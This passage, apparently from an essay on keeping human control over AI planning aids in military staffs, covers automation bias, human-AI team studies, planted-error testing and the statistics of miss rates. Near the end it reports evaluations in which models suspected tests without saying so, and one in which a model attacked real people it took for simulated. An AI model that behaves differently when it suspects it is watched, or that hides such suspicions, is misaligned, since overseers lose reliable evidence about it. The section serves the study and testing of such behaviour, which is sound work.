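Shereshevsky raises a separate worry, which he calls theoretical. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. If people identify 100 lawful targets in a year and software identifies 50 in a day, that restraint may disappear even if officers judge every recommendation well. Better presentation improves single decisions but does not help a commander judge how many strikes are too many.

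### Why a planning staff may behave differently

The cadets could check an aircraft against a guide, but a planner cannot observe next Tuesday's traffic in advance. People who cannot observe the facts directly have less reason to prefer their own judgement, so planners may rely on the software much more than the cadets did.

The West Point advice was also wrong about as often as it was right. A useful planning aid would be right far more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. A staff that has seen 40 good bus schedules in a row will probably read the next one less carefully.

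None of the three experiments tested errors of omission in a plan, though omissions may be the greater danger. The aircraft task always gave participants something to accept or reject. In the evacuation, the aid may fail to mention that the hospital road must stay clear, and then even a suspicious planner has no advice to question.

Rejecting advice also has different consequences in a survey than in real planning. Someone who declines to approve a strike in a survey has made the cautious choice and can move on, but a planner who rejects a convoy route has to find another one, and delay may also endanger civilians. Officers also plan in teams, with tired colleagues and a commander waiting. These differences mostly suggest that a staff will accept more machine advice than the experiments imply, but that is an inference rather than a measured result.

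### Why vigilance alone is not enough

Making planners more watchful can lower accuracy if it also leads them to overrule correct advice. Suppose an aid gives 1,000 recommendations and 900 of them are right. The planners correct half of the 100 errors, which adds 50 right answers, but they also overrule a tenth of the 900 right answers, which removes 90. The team ends up with 860 right answers, or 86%, compared with 90% if it had accepted every recommendation.

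Let *a* be the share of the aid's answers that are right, *c* the share of its errors that people correct, and *f* the share of its right answers that they wrongly overrule. The team's accuracy is *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*. People improve on the aid only if *c*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). With an aid that is right 90% of the time, they must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overrule a right one. At 97%, they must be more than 32 times as likely, so a more accurate aid is harder for people to improve on.

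Telling people to be more suspicious usually raises both *c* and *f*. The next table compares five invented staffs. In the last column, an uncaught error is assumed to do ten times as much damage as a needless change.

| Staff | Errors corrected, of 100 | Right answers overruled, of 900 | Right answers in the end | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Relaxed | 20 | 18 | 902 | 818 |
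| The staff in the example | 50 | 90 | 860 | 590 |
| Very suspicious | 80 | 180 | 800 | 380 |
| Good at telling right from wrong | 50 | 18 | 932 | 518 |

The very suspicious staff has the fewest right answers but also does the least damage. The evacuation planners should therefore be hard to convince about the bridge, where an error could kill people, and accept advice more readily about bus loads, where an error might leave three seats empty. The staff in the bottom row gets the most answers right. It is no more watchful than the staff in the example, but it overrules correct advice less often, and good presentation should help planners do the same.

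In some tasks, a person should not intervene. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) notes that US Navy pilots keep their hands off the controls while a catapult launches their F/A-18, because manual correction makes a crash more likely.

### What studies of human-AI teams have found

The example is invented, but the pattern is common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* expresses differences in standard deviations, with 0.2 considered small and 0.5 medium.

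People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). One research team used the same design for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

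Combinations of people and AI did worse on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of answers (effect size −0.27) than on tasks where they created something (0.19, though this gain could be due to chance). This suggests that AI may help more when it drafts an order with a planner than when the planner approves or rejects a route it has ranked.

These were mostly older systems, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect. The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), have since covered generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (effect size 0.53) and again did worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (−0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes are for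 that second comparison, and the researchers checked the agents' work on small samples.

Individual studies differ widely on how much people gain from working with a model. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which doctors scored 74% on diagnosis without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. By contrast, in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who planned stock with a language model did about 10% better than whichever of the two did better alone. Deciding how much fuel to bring forward for the buses is a similar task, so a staff may find such gains in logistics.

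All these figures depend on having a known right answer. There is none for how to weigh the patients' comfort against the risk of enemy observers, and a commander who overrules the aid on that point has not made an error. For questions of fact, though, a designer should know whether the staff or the aid is usually better before deciding how to present the advice.

### Explanations and source data

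An explanation such as "the northern route is fastest and the bridge is passable" gives planners the aid's reasons for a recommendation, but it wouldn't prompt them to check the bridge. Showing the source data as well, in this case an engineer survey that is seven days old with no later report, would prompt them to telephone the engineers.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 update, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone than experiments without them. But the two groups of experiments may also differ in other ways, and the researchers say the comparison does not establish a cause. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) cites earlier work in which explanations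 did not reliably help when people and AI were about equally accurate.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, had 153 people predict whether a US university would admit applicants. They picked hard cases, on which the AI was right only about half the time. One group saw how much each part of an application, such as the grades, had contributed to the AI's prediction. This group was right 52.4% of the time, no better than people working alone. But it rated its confidence at 6.0 on a seven-point scale, while people working alone rated theirs at 5.6. When the AI was wrong, the group was also wrong 65% of the time.

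For a planning aid, showing source data is probably the better choice. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's blog, the explanation in *Black Box Warfare* consisted of three points of source data. Another commenter there reasonably objects that analysts who see some of the inputs cannot tell what the software has left out. The aid should therefore list what it looked for and did not find, such as "no traffic report for the hill road since Monday".

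If a plan rests on 50 facts and checking the source of each takes two minutes, the staff needs an hour and 40 minutes to check them all. The display should therefore start with the few facts that would change the plan if they were false.

### Stated uncertainty

An aid can direct planners' attention by marking the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose it marks 200 of the 1,000 recommendations, and these contain 60 of the 100 errors. The planners check only those 200, with the same skill as before. They correct half of the 60 errors, which adds 30 right answers, and overrule a tenth of the 140 right answers, which removes 14. The team now has 916 right answers instead of 860, and has done only a fifth of the checking. But the other 40 errors go unexamined, so the staff should still check any answer that could lead to deaths, even if the aid has not marked it.

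This works only if the stated confidence is accurate, so that about 70% of the recommendations marked 70% turn out right. The West Point experiment shows what could happen otherwise. It described the source of some advice as extensively tested and the source of other advice as still being tested. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often after the first description (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public hardly reacted to the difference. The cadets responded sensibly, since testing is normally a reason to trust a source. But in this experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so it also made the cadets more willing to follow wrong advice.

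Planners may also misread what a percentage refers to. An aid might calculate a 95% probability that the northern route is the fastest on its map, and a hurried officer could take this as a 95% chance that the buses will get through. Plain wording such as "fastest in 95 of 100 simulated runs, all assuming the bridge is open" takes more screen space but prevents that mistake. When the aid has no basis for a number, it should display "unknown".

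### A judgement recorded before the advice appears

If planners write down their own answer first, the aid cannot influence it. The staff can then concentrate on the cases where the two disagree. For example, if a question has two possible answers, the planner is right 80% of the time, the aid is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree in 74% of cases. Their shared answer will be right in 97% of those. In the other 26%, the aid will be right about 69% of the time, so the staff can beat the aid by examining only these cases and settling more than 69% of them correctly.

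The assumption that errors are unrelated is essential. If planner and aid both rely on the same week-old survey, their agreement adds no evidence about the bridge. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* includes a mathematical term for such shared errors and relates it to earlier findings that people who influence one another can become less accurate as a group.

Judging first did not prevent overreliance in the admissions experiment. Participants who saw explanations had all made their own predictions first, yet they switched to the AI's answer in about half of the cases where they disagreed with it. The cadets also answered first, but they mostly kept their answers. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice before answering, so neither shows how much answering first helps.

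It can also make people stubborn. An officer who has announced a preferred route to the whole staff may defend it even after good evidence turns up against it. Keeping entries private would reduce that pressure. If the software requires an entry for every bus, planners will soon type anything to get past the screen. For most headquarters, a few entries would be enough, perhaps on the route, the departure time and the fact most likely to make the plan fail.

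### Several options without a ranking

Planners tend to study the top options in a ranked list and skip the rest, as the fictional Major Mahomes did. Without the ranking, they have to find their own reasons for a choice. None of the experiments above compared ranked and unranked lists, so the case for unranked lists rests mostly on reasoning about how rankings work.

Planners may read the first option as the favourite even when the numbers are left out, so the aid can shuffle the options for each planner. It should also choose options that depend on different facts, so that one unusable bridge cannot rule out all of them.

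Leaving options unranked is risky when one is plainly bad. If a route passes within range of enemy guns, presenting it the same way as the others makes it look acceptable, and a tired staff might choose it because it is short. The aid should show the danger beside the route. Withholding a good ranking also leads to worse choices on narrow technical questions. If software is much better than people at finding the fastest loading sequence, planners who have to compare five sequences by eye will probably pick a slower one. A sensible compromise is to leave the ranking out only where the order depends on what the commander values.

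Comparing options without a ranking also takes longer, so a staff in a hurry should ask for fewer of them.

### Reflection machines

A *reflection machine* asks people questions about their decision instead of recommending one. Its designers proposed it for doctors and have built a proof of concept. In the evacuation, a planner might enter the northern route and get questions like these:

- Which single fact would make you change this choice?
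- Your first choice and your reserve both cross the bridge. What will the buses do if it closes?
- The plan has patients boarding at 0400. Who has confirmed that with the hospital?

When the software only asks questions, the planner has to do the thinking and has no machine answer to accept blindly. Questions can also expose omissions by covering matters the plan never mentions. The Fort Polk brigade used AI in a similar way to prepare awkward questions for a staff meeting.

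Little evidence so far shows that such questions improve decisions, and the overruling calculation is a reason for caution. A question can sound like a hint that something is wrong. If it leads planners to abandon good choices as readily as bad ones, the plan gets worse. A trial should therefore count both the right and the wrong decisions that people change after a question.

People also tire of questions. At two minutes each, 60 questions take two hours, and planners will soon give stock answers to standard ones. But if the aid asks too rarely, planners may not be ready to reflect when it does. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) warns that people may get distracted or lose motivation if a system seldom requires them to think about moral values. Questions are probably best timed for when an answer can still change something, before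 the commander chooses a route and before the announcement to residents.

### Arguing with the aid

Ma and colleagues tested a more demanding method, which they call *deliberative AI*. In their admissions experiment, a second group entered how much each part of an application counted for or against the applicant. The AI then displayed its own weights, pointed out the largest differences and discussed them through a chatbot. Either side could change its view. The AI updated its opinion on each point with this formula:

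new opinion = [(1 − *U*) × *A* + *S* × *H*] / [(1 − *U*) + *S*]

Here *A* is the AI's estimate, *H* is the person's, *U* is the AI's uncertainty and *S* is the strength of the person's argument. *U* and *S* range from 0 to 1. Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades add 13 points to the chance of admission, and the person estimates that they subtract 5. If *U* is 0.2 and *S* is 0.4, the AI's estimate falls to 7 points. If *S* is 0.8 instead, it falls to 4.

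| Result | Explanations | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong | 65% | 47% |
| Wrong when the AI was right | 29% | 32% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 51% | 23% |
| Median time per case | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

Deliberation mainly helped people resist bad advice. The small difference in the third row could be due to chance, and so could the deliberation group's lead over people who worked without AI. Participants trusted the deliberative AI less than the other group trusted its explanations, but 43 of 48 thought the discussion had helped them.

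Ma and colleagues warn that the advantage may not hold for a more accurate AI. According to the overruling formula, if people kept the same error rates with an aid that is right 90% of the time, both groups would be right in about 67% of cases, far less often than the aid alone. People would probably learn to trust a better aid more, so this is not a forecast, but it shows that a method that works well with poor advice may bring little benefit with good advice.

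The formula would also need changing for military use. In the experiment, a language model scored the person's argument for qualities such as clarity, logic and evidence. An articulate officer with a false belief might get a high score, and the aid would then move towards that belief. Planners should be able to argue about how much an early departure is worth, but the aid should change its record of facts, such as whether a bridge has collapsed, only when someone enters a new report.

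Judgements also take longer than explanations. At 236 seconds each, 60 judgements would take almost four hours, compared with 33 minutes for explanations. Five judgements would take about 20 minutes, which a staff can often spare if it chooses them well.

### One hour before the briefing

Suppose the evacuation staff has 60 minutes left. For the first 10 minutes, two planners and the engineer officer each write down the route they prefer and the fact they trust least, without seeing the aid's work. The aid then shows three routes in random order, with the source and age of every fact that could stop the convoy. The staff spends 20 minutes reviewing them and notices that two routes depend on a single old survey, so the engineer sends someone to look at the bridge.

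The planners use the next 10 minutes to challenge the aid's forecasts of traffic on the hill road and of the time patients need to board. They spend the last 20 asking what the buses will do if the bridge is closed and writing down the answer. A clerk spot-checks the bus loads and distances with a calculator.

If the commander moves the briefing 10 minutes earlier, the staff should cut the time for challenging the aid's routes and keep the first 10 minutes, when planners choose routes without the aid. Once they have seen the aid's routes, they can no longer find out what they would have chosen on their own.

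## Testing whether planners are in control

A staff can follow that whole routine and still do whatever the aid suggests, so somebody has to test whether its planners are in control. The quality of the plan is a poor measure of this. If an aid picks a good route 95% of the time, officers who approve everything it suggests will also pick a good route 95% of the time. And a commander who knowingly accepts a slower convoy to keep patients with their carers may score badly with an umpire who judges plans by speed, even though the decision was entirely the commander's.

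Similarly, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) at TNO treat compliance with rules as only weak evidence of control, because a team can follow its guidelines by coincidence.

### Five measures

Testers can measure control more directly by checking the conditions it depends on.

| What planners should be able to do | How to test it | Condition for control |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the plan | Away from the screen, each officer says why the buses take this route and what would make it fail | Understanding of the situation |
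| Predict the aid's output | Officers see a new case and write down what the aid will recommend | Understanding of the system; ability to predict |
| Notice the aid's errors | Testers put wrong recommendations into its output | Understanding of the situation and the system |
| Change the plan in time | A road closes, and testers time how long the drivers wait for a new order | Influence; time |
| Decide differently when the reasons change | The commander changes the intent, and testers compare the plans | Freedom of choice; tracking |

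Planners can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a planner may predict the aid's choices perfectly because it always picks the shortest road, but have no way to make it pick a different one.

Each measure can overstate how much control planners have. An officer asked to explain the plan may repeat the aid's explanation, so the tester should ask about something that explanation left out. The tester should compare planners' predictions of the aid's recommendations with a baseline, because if the aid recommends the northern route in 80% of cases, a planner who always answers "northern" will be right 80% of the time. The tester should also judge speed against the deadline. A staff that needs 55 minutes to redo the bus schedule can't control it if the road closes 40 minutes before departure.

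*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* describes a focus group in which five experts looked for objective measures of meaningful human control. They thought that situation awareness and performance could measure parts of the tracing condition.

### TNO's triage experiments

TNO has run two experiments to measure control itself. In both, participants worked in a simulated hospital during a pandemic and had to send each patient to intensive care, to a ward or home, with too few beds for everyone. They triaged 16 patients alone, then 16 more under each of three arrangements. In one, software gave advice. In another, the participant and the software divided the patients. In the third, the software decided everything, using values the participant had stated beforehand.

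In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) asked seven health professionals to think aloud during the task and interviewed them afterwards. When the advice differed from their own first opinion, many took this as a sign to change their decision. One of them said, "All those other doctors probably know best," although the advice came from ten people who were not experts.

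Under time pressure, the professionals mostly didn't read the software's explanations. One complained that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients. When the software decided everything, they felt neither in control nor responsible, even though it was applying their own values. Van der Waa and colleagues warn that people who don't feel responsible won't be motivated to exercise control. A commander who sets the intent and criteria in the morning and first sees the plan at night could easily feel the same way.

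In the second experiment, Van den Bosch and colleagues tested 21 people with no medical background and measured three kinds of control.

| Kind of control | How the researchers measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective: the person feels in control | Questionnaires, including how content participants were with four of their decisions | No significant difference between working alone and the three arrangements |
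| Normative: the team follows the guidelines | An experienced ambulance nurse judged which decisions complied | 54% complied overall; the share was highest when person and software divided the patients |
| Moral: the team follows the person's own values | Comparison of decisions with values stated in a questionnaire | Scores close to zero throughout |

Participants felt about equally in control whether they made every decision or none, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the large difference in what they did. The measure of moral control failed. The researchers suspect that asking people whether, say, age should count did not make them think hard enough about their values. A tester who wants to know a commander's priorities should therefore ask the commander to choose between concrete plans.

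The compliance figures also have problems. Everyone worked alone first, so some of the later improvement may come from practice. The nurse also judged each patient without considering how many beds were left. A participant who kept the last intensive care bed free for someone sicker could therefore count as breaking the guidelines, even though the decision may have been well-reasoned. Umpires at a planning exercise could make the same mistake if they mark each part of a plan separately.

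### Testing software that does not stay the same

The TNO software followed simple fixed rules. Newer planning aids are often agents, which choose their own sources, remember earlier sessions and pass work to other agents. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether established test methods still work for such systems in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions about the tested system that these practices rest on, which fall into four groups, and found that agents weaken all eight.

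- **Specifiability:** testers can describe in advance what the system may do and what information it will receive. An agent that decides for itself which databases to search breaks this assumption.
- **Stability:** the system behaves next week as it did in the test. An aid that remembers last week's planning may not, even if nobody has updated it.
- **Composability:** parts that work separately also work together. One agent may write a sound fuel plan and another a sound medical plan, but each may assume a different departure time.
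- **Supervisability:** a person can understand what the system is doing and has the time and authority to stop it.

Richard and colleagues call supervisability the largest gap, but they do not assess it, because that would take experiments on people and a measured baseline of how the software behaves. They inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of systems and methods, without testing any system. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems.

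Richard and colleagues' main advice is to make narrower claims. No affordable test can support the broad claim that planners control the aid, but a tester can check whether trained brigade planners notice outdated bridge surveys when they use a particular version of the aid that starts with an empty memory. The tester then has to argue that the test conditions match those in the field, and the researchers think this argument is usually the weakest part of the case.

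They also recommend recording which recommendations officers reject and why, since a high approval rate can reflect either a good aid or mere habit.

### People alone, the aid alone, and both together

A test should start by comparing plans for the same evacuation made by staffs without the aid, by the aid alone, and by other staffs with the aid. If the same staffs work both with and without the aid, each should plan the evacuation of two similarly difficult towns, one with the aid and one without. Half the staffs should start with the aid so that practice does not favour either method.

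The staffs that work alone show what planners would have decided for themselves. They need to plan a kind of operation they have trained for, which the participants in DASH-3 did not. Otherwise, the comparison will make the aid look too good. The aid's solo runs show which errors it makes on its own. Because an agent can give different answers to the same question, testers should run it many times with the same model, settings, documents and starting memory. Richard and colleagues cite a review in which seven of ten recent ways of coordinating agents had reported effects smaller than the normal variation between runs, so a comparison based on a single run of each method could easily have ranked the worse one higher.

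An AI judge could mark hundreds of these runs cheaply, but testers should check its marks against those of experienced planners. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, researchers rewrote the reasoning in an agent's record without changing its actions, and the AI judges' false positive rate rose by up to 90%.

The staffs should work under realistic time pressure, with a briefing at a fixed hour, other duties, interruptions and some lost sleep. Two of the seven health professionals in the TNO experiment thought patients arrived too fast. Unrealistically high pressure makes planners look more dependent on the aid than they are, and a quiet classroom has the opposite effect. Running one session with the normal planning time and another with half of it would show which checks staffs drop first when hurried.

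### Planted errors

When planners and the aid work together, testers can't tell from a good score which of them produced it. Testers therefore add *planted errors*, wrong recommendations deliberately inserted into the aid's output.

| Kind of error | In the evacuation | Where planners could find the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated fact | A week-old survey lists the bridge as passable | The survey date, or the engineers |
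| Omission | The constraints leave out the hospital road | The division's order |
| Wrong calculation | 40 buses carry 2,400 people per trip | The number of seats |
| Misread intent | The schedule saves an hour by separating patients from carers | The commander's intent |
| Shared weakness | The aid calls two routes over one bridge independent | The map |
| Slanted ranking | The aid always puts residents of one district on the second trip | A comparison of several schedules |

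The last column matters because planners could catch an undiscoverable error only by luck. A slanted ranking is the hardest error to plant fairly, since each schedule may look reasonable by itself. In *Intelligent decision support in medical triage*, van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) used the triage task to study whether people resist biased advice. In an earlier thesis, *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, van der Stigchel (2021) gave participants either a biased or an unbiased agent. Planners could be compared in the same way.

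Planners can notice an AI system's error and still be slow to correct it, as happened in a wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a team that used Donovan, a system running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Donovan proposed a plan that looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players realised this after 30 minutes, yet one of them answered, "The machine said it was okay." The team was slow to adjust and nearly lost the game.

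Testers should record separately whether someone noticed each error, told the others and got the plan changed. If a staff succeeds 90% of the time at each step, it corrects only 73% of the errors.

In another War College exercise, on a Chinese cyber-attack, Army strategists left Taiwan out of their policy proposals, and the AI did not raise it either. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot, by design, reason about situations without precedent. But they call their evidence anecdotal, and one exercise with GPT-4o, which was far behind the best models of late 2026, is too little to support that conclusion. The strategists also ended up with a much less aggressive policy than the AI had first recommended, so they were not simply following it. Still, the exercise shows why tests should include omissions, since planners and software can both miss them.

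Most of the aid's output in the test should be correct, and testers should count how often planners wrongly overrule it. Otherwise, a staff that rejects everything would get a perfect score. The umpires need a list of the planted errors so that they can keep those errors out of real orders.

### How many errors are enough

A staff that catches all 30 planted errors in a test could still miss nearly 10% of such errors in the long run.

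Let *m* be the true miss rate and *n* the number of planted errors. If each error is an independent trial, the chance of catching all of them is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. A staff that misses one error in 20 would still catch all 30 in about 21% of tests, so a perfect score is weak evidence that the true miss rate is below 5%. At 95% confidence, testers can rule out only miss rates that would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time. These are rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 9.5% for 30 errors.

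| Planted errors | Errors missed | Upper limit on the true miss rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 45% |
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 0 | Just under 5% |
| 93 | 1 | Just under 5% |
| 124 | 2 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | 0 | Just under 1% |

To support a claim that it misses under 5% of errors, the staff must catch all 59 errors in a test. Testers have to fix the number of errors beforehand. If they plan for 59 but extend the test to 93 after one miss, a staff with a true miss rate of exactly 5% has about a 7.5% chance of passing instead of at most 5%.

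The first row of the table shows the problem with mixing different kinds of error. If only 5 of the 59 errors were omissions, the staff could still miss up to 45% of omissions. To support the same claim about omissions alone, the test would need 59 omissions.

All these figures assume independent trials, but repeated trials with the same staff are not independent. If a staff's engineer officer always checks dates, the staff will catch every outdated survey, and testers will learn little from the tenth that they did not learn from the first. Planners also search harder once they have found one planted error. If a single staff faces all 59 trials, the result may not apply to any other staff.

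Statisticians can estimate the effect with a correlation, *r*. It is 0 if results from the same staff are no more alike than results from different staffs, and 1 if each staff catches either everything or nothing. With *k* errors per staff, dividing the total number of errors by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r* gives roughly the equivalent number of independent trials. Suppose each staff faces five errors and *r* is 0.2. The divisor is then 1.8, so 30 errors are equivalent to about 17 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 9.5% to about 16%. The 59 errors are equivalent to about 33 trials, and the limit rises from 5% to about 9%. Getting the limit back below 5% would take 107 errors, spread over 22 staffs.

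The software adds a similar problem. Richard and colleagues note that each step an agent takes depends on the one before, and that correlated errors can make results look more certain than they are. If the aid retains information from the first trial, it is also not quite the same aid in the second.

Few armies could spare 22 brigade staffs for a test. It would be more practical to give many individual planners short cases at a desk, which could provide many trials of common errors such as outdated surveys. Full exercises could then concentrate on errors that only a whole staff can make, such as two sections each assuming that the other has checked the bridge. Whoever reports the results should give the upper limit as well as the score.

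### A change of intent halfway through

Halfway through the exercise, the commander changes the intent. The evacuation originally had to finish before dawn, but now patients must travel with their carers, even if the last bus leaves two hours later. Before the exercise, the testers wrote down which parts of the plan should change in response, such as the boarding order, and which should not, such as the fuel points.

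If the plan stays the same, the staff may have ignored the new intent, or the old plan may have been the best one for both versions. To avoid this ambiguity, testers can first give each version of the intent to staffs working alone, and then use only the changes that lead those staffs to different plans.

A changed plan can be ambiguous too. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent may reorder its priorities because it has new information or because it has misunderstood the commander, and that both can produce the same output. For instance, the aid might put carers on the patients' buses because of the new intent or because it has wrongly classed them as patients, and the two cases would look identical until the aid ran out of stretchers.

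In some runs, testers should tell the staff the commander's new intent but withhold it from the aid. If the aid keeps optimising for dawn and the planners override it, they are applying the commander's reasons to the plan themselves. If the old schedule reaches the drivers, the plan had depended on the aid's settings all along. Testers should keep timing until the drivers have a corrected order they can still follow, because correcting the schedule on the screen does not redirect the drivers.

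### Interviews afterwards

Testers should interview the officers separately, soon after the exercise and without access to the aid. Van den Bosch and colleagues showed participants four of their own decisions, picked at random, and asked how content they were with them. The researchers later doubted whether people could accurately rate an earlier state of mind. They suggest recreating the situation, having the participant make the decision again, and asking open questions about it.

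For the evacuation, a tester might ask an officer to recall the moment when the staff chose the northern route, and then ask what the officer knew about the bridge, who had decided, and what would have changed the decision. The tester can then compare the answers with the software's log, because an officer may sincerely remember studying the bridge survey when the log shows it was open for three seconds. The tester should reveal the planted errors only at the end, or the officers will start to remember having had doubts.

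The sample should include both officers who are new to the aid and officers who have experience with it. Van Diggelen and colleagues expect people to get better at predicting a system as they become familiar with it, so a test with only newcomers could underestimate control. But experienced users may also have stopped checking its output.

### Aids that suspect a test

Planners know they are in an exercise and probably check more carefully than usual. The software may also behave differently. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes AISI tests in which an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. Models do not always reveal such suspicions. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which an earlier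 model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

Testers need to know whether a planning aid's output changes when it suspects a test. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 and, in 43% of audit transcripts, linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. If an aid worked more carefully in exercises than in real operations, its solo results would look too good, and planners would learn to trust it more than they should.

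A model can make the opposite mistake and take a real situation for a test. In July 2026, during an AISI cyber evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that such people were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model suspects a simulation. So if a planning aid proposes a reckless convoy route during a test, testers should not excuse it on the grounds that the aid had noticed the town was fictional.

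Planted errors are less vulnerable to this problem because testers write them and can insert them after the aid has finished, so the number that planners catch does not depend directly on whether the aid detects a test. The results of the solo runs do depend on this, and testers can check them in two ways. They can give the aid the same task twice, once with an invented country and the word "exercise" on every message, and once with those clues removed. They can also run the aid on records of past operations and compare its errors there with those in the exercise. If the results differ, the exercise figures are not a safe guide to real use, but matching results don't settle the question, because the aid may have detected that both were tests.

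## Keeping control while the aid is in use

A test result applies only to the version of the aid, the data and the people in the test. Within a year, most of that will have changed as officers move to other posts, the manufacturer updates the model, and the headquarters gets missions that the testers never considered. Through such changes, a staff can lose control without anyone deciding to give it up, much as the radar crews before the Black Hawk shootdown gradually stopped handing over helicopters.

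### How control fades

Data goes out of date even if the software doesn't change. If a database lists 1,000 sites and 1% of them change their use each year, about 10 entries will be wrong after one year without a review, and about 96 after ten. The aid will display the wrong entries in the same way as the right ones. Staffs mostly refresh the data they use often, so errors build up in the data on places nobody has thought about for years, and a new operation may suddenly depend on that data.

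A faster tempo shortens reviews. If the evacuation staff gets a new bus schedule every hour, an officer has time to check each one for 20 minutes. If a new schedule arrives every 10 minutes, the officer no longer has that time, even though the sign-off procedure is the same.

An aid that works well gives a headquarters a reason to move its reviewers elsewhere. Suppose a reviewer catches one serious error in every 200 plans, and the headquarters makes ten plans a month. If the reviewer is moved, the first error they would have caught will occur after 20 months on average, and until then the move will look like a success.

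A software update can improve the aid and still weaken planners' control. Suppose the old version often got travel times wrong, so officers learned to recalculate them. The new version gets travel times right but sometimes omits a constraint from the division's order. It makes fewer errors overall, but officers who are still checking travel times may miss the omitted constraint.

New kinds of mission cause a similar problem. A brigade that has used the aid for a year of supply runs has good reason to trust it for that work. When the evacuation comes, the officers will probably trust it just as much, even though its four-hour limit on routes made sense only for supply drivers.

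Planners also lose skills they stop practicing. An officer who has not measured a road for two years may no longer notice that a travel time is implausible, and a new officer may never have learned to. This loss goes unnoticed as long as the aid works.

A headquarters can watch for an early sign of each change and decide beforehand how to respond. The thresholds below are invented, and a real headquarters should set its own from its test results.

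| Change | Early sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | Officers accept more than half of all outdated records without asking for a new report | Stop ranking options that depend on those records until someone has checked them |
| Faster tempo | The median review takes less than half as long as it did in the tests | Produce fewer plans |
| Fewer reviewers | Plans per reviewer rise by a quarter | Restore the post, or cut the number of plans to match |
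| Software update | The aid's answers to a fixed set of old cases change | Keep the old version until the staff has tested the new one |
| New kind of mission | Planners type important facts into the comments because the aid has no field for them | Plan by hand, and use the aid only for searches and arithmetic |
| Fading skills | The staff needs much longer than last year to plan without the aid | Schedule more planning without it |

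Overrule rates are easy to collect but harder to interpret. Suppose planners receive 50 recommendations a week from the aid and normally overrule 8% of them. By chance, they would overrule none in about 1.5% of weeks, or a little less than once a year. If planners start accepting recommendations out of habit and the true rate falls to 2%, they will overrule none in about 36% of weeks. A headquarters that treats a week with no overrules as a warning would then get one within three weeks on average.

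The overrule rate also falls when the aid improves. To find out whether the aid has improved or the planners are missing more errors, the headquarters can give the staff a practice case with ten planted errors. A staff that used to catch 90% of such errors would almost never catch five or fewer by chance, so a score that low means that the planners have changed. A rising overrule rate is also worth investigating, because either the aid has become worse or the staff trusts it less.

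### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. NATO has bought a version of the system.

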